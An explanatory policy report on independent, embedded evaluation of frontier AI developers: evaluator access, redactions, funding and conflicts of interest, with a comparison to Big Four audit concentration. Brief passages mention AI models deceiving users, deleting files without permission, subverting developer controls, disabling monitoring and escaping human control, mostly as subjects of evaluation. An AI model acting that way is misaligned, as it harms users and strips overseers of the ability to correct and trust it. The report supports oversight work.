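AI developers don't pay all of these organisations. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from the leading developers, and Transluce is working at OpenAI without a fee. But these organisations still need developers to give them access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, because national AI institutes also test models, but it fairly describes most of the work in this section.

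### Five pledges and an accord

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly from their own offices, through whatever access the developer gave them. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. The leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluation, according to *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

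On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants federal agencies to use for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of checks. A company that trains and deploys the most capable models should:

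- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

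The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). No regulator checks whether a company's chosen evaluator is independent or competent.

The work the companies had promised could require roughly 144 people at any one time. That assumes each of the six signatories chooses four evaluators, as OpenAI later did, and each evaluator sends six people, as Apollo is doing (6 × 4 × 6 = 144). The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, so each would have to supply twelve people and still do its other work. At least one member, the Center for Democracy & Technology, is mainly a policy organisation.

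Expert evaluators such as METR and Apollo are scarce, but this gives them less bargaining power than scarcity normally would. If they refuse to work under poor terms, a developer can still satisfy a voluntary accord with a less expert evaluator or a shorter, narrower assessment. Evaluators also have few potential clients. One that falls out with OpenAI loses access to some of the most important models in the world, which no other client can provide.

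According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives also objected that the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies. That gave large commercial firms an opportunity.

### Anthropic appoints Accenture

On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) and test the safeguards meant to prevent misuse.

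Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to staff. An outside tester who receives a finished model can find out that it sometimes deceives users, but an embedded evaluator might also learn that engineers noticed this months earlier and released the model anyway. Anthropic wants these evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents, but it acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

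Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $400 million a year in total. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computing and office space, $400 million would pay for 800 people, more than five times the 144 in the calculation above. The companies' expectation is not a binding commitment, and some of the money may go to training and tools. Even so, no other increase in the supply of evaluators announced in 2026 was nearly as large.

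Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, under the client-pays model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced this, it said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. Under a pooled fund, several developers would contribute and someone else would choose and pay the evaluators.

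Accenture was also already an important business partner. On 9 December 2025 the two companies announced a joint practice, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, to help large organisations use Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called its largest deployment ever. Anthropic also described a joint product to help companies adopt AI across their engineering teams, and a "Center of Excellence" that both companies would fund.

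If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude Code sometimes deletes files it has no permission to touch, a blunt report would hurt Anthropic and make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell projects built around Claude Code. The evaluators' own employer would lose money from the finding, so Anthropic wouldn't have to pressure them to soften the report.

Accenture may be able to resist this pressure. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion in fees, the $200 million a year would be well under 1% of its annual revenue, which is tens of billions of dollars. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could depend far more on a single relationship. Accenture also has clients who would blame it if Claude damaged their systems, so it has a motive to find faults early. It could keep Faculty's evaluators apart from its sales staff and ensure that nobody's bonus depends on Claude. But outsiders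 would need to check these measures, because Accenture would have the most incentive to drop them when a finding was most damaging.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, a few days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Claude's success, but it also means that one part of Accenture will see Anthropic's unreleased models while another helps sell OpenAI's models.

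### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose specialists instead of a consulting company, and gave them less access than Altman had promised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had first published four areas for outside assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often grant such a delay because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response.

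On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the plans for each:

- Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke them into doing it, whether they have tried it during OpenAI's own use, and whether anyone could detect it from their reasoning.
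- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Transluce will review whether OpenAI's internal tests are good at catching deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

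Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like ordinary contract work. He cited The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a purchase gives a developer another way to influence its evaluator, even if no sale takes place.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of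 what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, will receive the full version. So if Transluce found serious deception in one of those models, the committee would know, but the public wouldn't learn of it from the published report.

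According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, and Apollo had no logs to prove it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but couldn't publish the engineer's account.

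NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had pledged. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does. The accord requires an independent evaluator but, unlike Altman's pledge, doesn't promise the evaluator an employee's access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

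### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The forum asks developers to meet five minimum conditions, which cover independence, a range of evaluators, openness, protection from retaliation, and access.

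The independence condition matters most for Accenture. An AI developer should not own or govern its embedded evaluator or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The table compares Accenture's and Transluce's arrangements with the main requirements.

| The Forum's requirement | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
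|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator | Separate company | Separate nonprofit |
| No other significant commercial business | Joint business group, joint products and a very large Claude Code deployment | No fee for the pilot; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| More than one evaluator | METR has also assessed Anthropic | One of four |
| Publication, with redactions only for critical interests such as security and privacy | Rules unsettled when Anthropic announced the deal | OpenAI can request removal of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
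| Funding that continues after unwelcome findings | Anthropic pays directly | No fee to lose, but OpenAI controls future access |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access comparable to an employee's | Less than an employee's |

Accenture fails the commercial business requirement. The Forum's letter doesn't define "significant", but almost any definition would include a dedicated business group and 30,000 trained staff. Transluce is much more independent but has much less access. An evaluator can have both, since Anthropic has also given wide access to METR, which takes no money from the company.

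The Forum has an interest in these rules too. A ban on other significant business would exclude most large consulting companies, many of which sell AI projects, and leave more work to the Forum's members. That doesn't make the rule wrong. Hinton and Russell have no evaluation company to protect, and Anthropic says that paying an evaluator directly is second best. But if developers followed the rule immediately, they would have to do without most of the new capacity Accenture has promised.

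The Forum has also written a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with a report to show the terms they worked under. METR used it for a report on several developers' risks in May 2026, and Transluce has promised to use it for the OpenAI pilot. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main rules on independence. Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

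These clauses are easier to satisfy than the letter. Anthropic probably doesn't control a company as large as Accenture, so Accenture might comply with both clauses just by disclosing its other business. Readers therefore still have to read the disclosures when an evaluation follows AEF-1.

### Shared donors and colleagues

Nonprofit evaluators avoid the commercial conflict, but they have other ties to the developers. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman described these ties in two blog posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has been a major funder of AI safety research.

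Some of the links are between evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI chose both organisations, so its four assessors may have less varied outlooks than four unconnected ones would. Other links are with developers. Page Hedley, who runs another Forum member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

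METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can reasonably trust the evaluators, and he doesn't claim that any of these ties changed a finding. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether an outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that oil companies' investors had funded the groups that judged the oil companies. Most people would want to know about such a link, although they couldn't tell from it whether a particular measurement was wrong.

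In his second post, he looks for gaps in AEF-1. One checklist question asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. It doesn't cover someone who left last month or who has a job offer. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
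- A person who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's May report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report doesn't mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had been a consultant to OpenAI, and had contributed to its safety document for the model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Talks about a future job are the most troubling of these. A former employee may feel loyalty to old colleagues or a grudge against them, but someone hoping for a job has a direct reason to please the company. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

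The clause on control leaves another gap because it covers only the developer under evaluation, not its competitors. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, provided the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't address donors' undisclosed holdings in AI companies or evaluators' fear of losing future access.

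### How much the replies answer

METR refuses money from developers, which removes the most direct form of pressure, since a developer has no fee to withdraw if METR publishes a damaging report. This doesn't answer the complaint about donors, because a philanthropist with shares in Anthropic could lose money from the same report. But a donor is usually less involved in the work than a client, and an evaluator with several donors can survive losing one.

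Disclosure also does some good. Bak-Coleman seems to have learned of the job talks from METR's own report, since he links to its disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist question required. But readers can't easily tell how much to discount a finding because one member of the team was hoping for a job. They could judge better if they could check the evidence, which is difficult when the developer can have parts of it removed.

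Stricter rules can prevent some conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a developer and evaluating it. Such a rule could have covered the job talks at METR if Anthropic and METR had adopted one.

The most practical reply is that few other people can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This is convincing for tasks such as METR's search through a huge training run, where someone who has never trained a large model might not recognise a fault. It is less convincing for checking whether a company told its board about an incident or followed its own rules before a release, because an experienced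 investigator from banking or aviation could do much of that work.

A shortage of experts also doesn't mean that those with company ties must have an equal say. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with relevant company ties join discussions but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect, according to Bak-Coleman. If an evaluator had 20 staff, eight of whom had left the developer within the past four years, excluding all eight would remove 40% of its team. Under a similar rule, the eight could help design tests and explain the developer's systems, while the other 12 would decide the report's conclusions.

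## METR inside Anthropic: wide access, redacted evidence

Anthropic gave METR much wider access than OpenAI has given Transluce, but removed much of the best evidence from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, a process called recursive self-improvement. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that outside oversight would then have to happen between an advance inside the company and its public disclosure.

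### Eleven weeks of access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, so METR had already been working there for nine weeks when the announcement came and had two weeks left.

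Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny puts the labour on the assessment at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is about 28 weeks of work for one person, or roughly half a year.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six people from METR could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff and read a private version of Anthropic's August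 Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

Anthropic could still decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

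Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how it expected the difficulty of tasks to vary, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

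Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, a doubling in the rate of progress would mean AI added 0.8 times the old rate. If the true rate were 1.3 times the old one, AI would have added only 0.24 times the old rate. If it were 3 times, AI would have added 1.6, nearly seven times as much. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

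Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Individual speed also differs from the overall speed of research, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

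METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

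METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could hardly have made that case. METR (2026) had already written in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk.

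### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

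METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss in a table, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The table below shows how the redactions affect a reader's ability to check the main findings.

| METR's finding | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark trend, its margin of error and the results under other assumptions | The scores of models that outsiders can't test, and redacted evidence behind the overall estimate |
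| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | The estimate, METR's doubts about it and some staff comments | Some of the evidence METR used to compare AI with other causes |
| No bottleneck has appeared that would stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private estimate | METR's comparison, with quotations | The other non-public parts of the Risk Report |

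Readers can therefore argue with METR about the benchmark trend, because they can see that a different assumption lowers 1.9 to 1.1 and may prefer that version. They can't examine the 80% in the same way. Someone who suspects that the researcher who credited hiring was right would need to compare hiring and progress in detail. Anthropic may have such a comparison, and METR may have seen it, but a reader can't tell.

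Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has METR's answer to one of the report's most important questions without the reasons for it. This is probably the most serious gap, because a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power for experiments could determine whether acceleration continues.

METR's right to disclose the redactions is still valuable. Without it, readers would have seen a fairly weak benchmark argument and assumed that METR had nothing better. Now they know that METR based its conclusions on more than that argument, though METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

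The assessment also gave outsiders some data they couldn't have collected. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

### Negotiating over publication

METR had previously worked under stricter terms. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of Anthropic's February report with five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review and redact any part of it. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected later projects to have different terms. Boero (2026)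 reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it could have blocked publication entirely. Sixteen days later, METR published the acceleration assessment under better terms but with far more redacted. This is probably because a developer that gives an evaluator more access also has more it wants to keep out of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report, while the other team saw the training data that competitors would most like to have.

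Other evaluators were negotiating over the same issue that autumn. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report of 13 October based on two people who knew about the talks. They said that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had made a similar promise. One of the two people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

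Anthropic replied that the report didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

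The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have the company's own staff watch them. Another was to ban evaluators from working at two AI developers at once. The ban would reduce one risk of leaks but make every evaluator depend on a single developer for access. METR, which now works with both companies, would have to give up one.

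### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

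The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information while doing a job that involved talking to an evaluator. But even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. Readers would find this harder to detect than a redaction, which an evaluator can report, because the evaluator can't report what an employee chose not to mention.

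### Should the evidence be public?

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish enough for other scientists to form their own view, so that those scientists have to trust only that the evaluator isn't lying. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra's reason is that an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on its own judgement, because there is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

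Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help write safety standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

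Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will redact some intellectual property. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra thought a careful reader of that report could still interpret the events about as well as METR could. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret its findings that well.

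The first of Cotra's benefits is close to what Anthropic wants to prevent, which is competitors learning from its data, though the two may involve different data. A description of how Anthropic catches an agent that disables its monitoring would help other companies become safer, while a chart showing which training method improved its models most would help them go faster. Anthropic should be able to publish much of the first kind of information while withholding the second, but an assessment of acceleration is mostly about the second.

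Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is partly about safety, because if rapid progress is dangerous, helping every developer speed up would harm the public as well as Anthropic's business. But a developer that cared only about profit would want to redact the same charts, so the company's motives are hard to judge. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the report couldn't have appeared otherwise.

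Evaluators can also be hacked. In an August security update, METR (2026) described two incidents it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. These incidents are a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, but they have less to do with what a finished report should contain.

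Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. METR's access did produce useful results, including the comparison between Anthropic's public and private estimates. But everyone else received mostly conclusions rather than the evidence METR saw.

One compromise would be to show the redacted evidence in confidence to someone other than the evaluator. On 27 November, the British politician Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

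Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still share them privately with a committee that had a duty to examine the risks.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated reason is that competitors would benefit, but this would happen only if the committee leaked the report. That is a real risk, since politicians and their staff may have weaker security than an AI company, but Anthropic could reduce it by letting members and a few technical advisers read the report in its London office. Anthropic already accepted some risk of this kind when it showed the material to METR.

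Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence or testify, so lawmakers wouldn't have to depend on the company's goodwill.

### Would more evaluators get better terms?

OpenAI chose four evaluators for its pilot, but its terms still resemble those METR had at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

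The ban on removing unfavourable findings is better than an unlimited right to redact, but OpenAI could often get around it. If Apollo found that a training method rewarded deception, OpenAI would have to leave the finding in but could legitimately remove confidential details of the method. Readers might then be unable to tell how serious the problem was.

Competition among more evaluators is unlikely to improve these terms, because a developer that can choose among twenty evaluators can more easily find one that accepts a broad redaction right. Judging by Anthropic's reply to Reuters, new evaluators may also start with less freedom than established ones. Evaluators would have to refuse bad terms together to gain bargaining power, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions might help them do that. Even then, a developer could use a consulting company that hadn't joined them.

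METR's terms at Anthropic improved during 2026, from a possible veto to a right of redaction. METR's record and Amodei's public promises probably mattered more than the number of evaluators. Competition between developers may also have helped, since OpenAI made its own promise within days of Anthropic's. A developer that wants to seem more open than its competitor has a reason to offer better terms, at least while people are paying attention.

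More evaluators could also let readers compare judgments of the same evidence. If Anthropic let a second team examine the redacted evidence, and that team attributed 40% of the acceleration to AI instead of 80%, readers would learn that the answer depended heavily on who was judging. If both teams arrived at about 80%, readers could have more confidence in the figure without seeing the charts. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But Anthropic would decide whether a second team got access and whether it saw the same records.

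Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this dependence prevents METR from being a meaningful check. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

That goes too far, because METR has since published a finding that Anthropic had played down in its own public report. But the comparison with banks is misleading. A bank supervisor has a legal right of access and can return after a critical report whether or not the bank agrees. Anthropic could refuse METR's next request for data if it found the November assessment too embarrassing, though it would get some bad publicity.

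## Company audit and the four largest accounting firms

Company auditors have the legal right of access that METR lacks at Anthropic, but their market became highly concentrated more than twenty years ago. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit nearly all of the largest companies in Britain and most of those in the United States. Governments have repeatedly studied these firms and tried to reduce their dominance, so there is evidence on both the harm from concentration and the remedies.

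### What an auditor checks

A statutory audit is a legally required check of a company's annual accounts by an outside accounting firm. Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor gathers evidence on whether the accounts give a fair picture and publishes an opinion alongside them. Suppose the kitchen goods retailer had grown into a listed company that reported £30 million of unsold stock. Its auditors might count the kettles in a sample of warehouses, compare recorded costs with suppliers' invoices, and question the managers' estimate of what the older stock would sell for. The CMA's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) warns that audits cannot be expected to prevent companies from failing.

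Company audit is another client-pays model, in which the company pays for its own audit and a committee of its board usually runs the selection. The rules are strictest for "public interest entities". *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026), published by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines these as banks, insurers and companies with securities on a regulated market.

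### How eight firms became four

In the 1980s, the eight largest accounting firms were known as the Big Eight. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young (now EY) and Deloitte & Touche. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998 to form PwC. That left five large firms, including KPMG and Arthur Andersen.

Andersen audited Enron, an energy trading company that hid debts outside its main accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as US regulators began to investigate. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and many clients left. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

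The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) that the four remaining large firms audited over 78% of US public companies, and that those clients accounted for 99% of public companies' sales.

Several sources give more recent figures. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) is a data vendor's count for the United States. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the firms' share by market value. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026) and the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) cover Britain, and the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024) covers the EU.

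| Market | Date | Big Four's share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class of US listed companies | March 2026 | About 90% of companies |
| All US public companies | 2026 | About 80% of market value |
| FTSE 100, the largest UK listed companies | May 2026 | 97% of companies |
| FTSE 350, which adds the next 250 | 2024 | 87% of audits, 98% of fees |
| UK public interest entities | 2024 | 60% of audits, 91% of fees |
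| EU public interest entities | 2021 | 59% of audits, 86% of audit revenue |

Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 FTSE 100 companies, and EY audited 22. Counting by clients, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 3 × 25² + 22² = 2,359. US authorities treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Smaller firms are gaining market share, but mostly among smaller clients. Their share of UK public interest audits rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, but they earned only 9% of the fees, so their average audit brought in about a seventh as much as a Big Four audit. *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the five largest firms outside the Big Four did nearly 18% of FTSE 250 audits in 2025, up from about 13% a year earlier.

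### Why the largest companies rarely choose anyone else

GAO found in 2003 that smaller accounting firms lacked staff, technical and industry expertise, capital, global reach and reputation, according to Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*. Of the companies GAO surveyed, 88% would not consider using a smaller firm.

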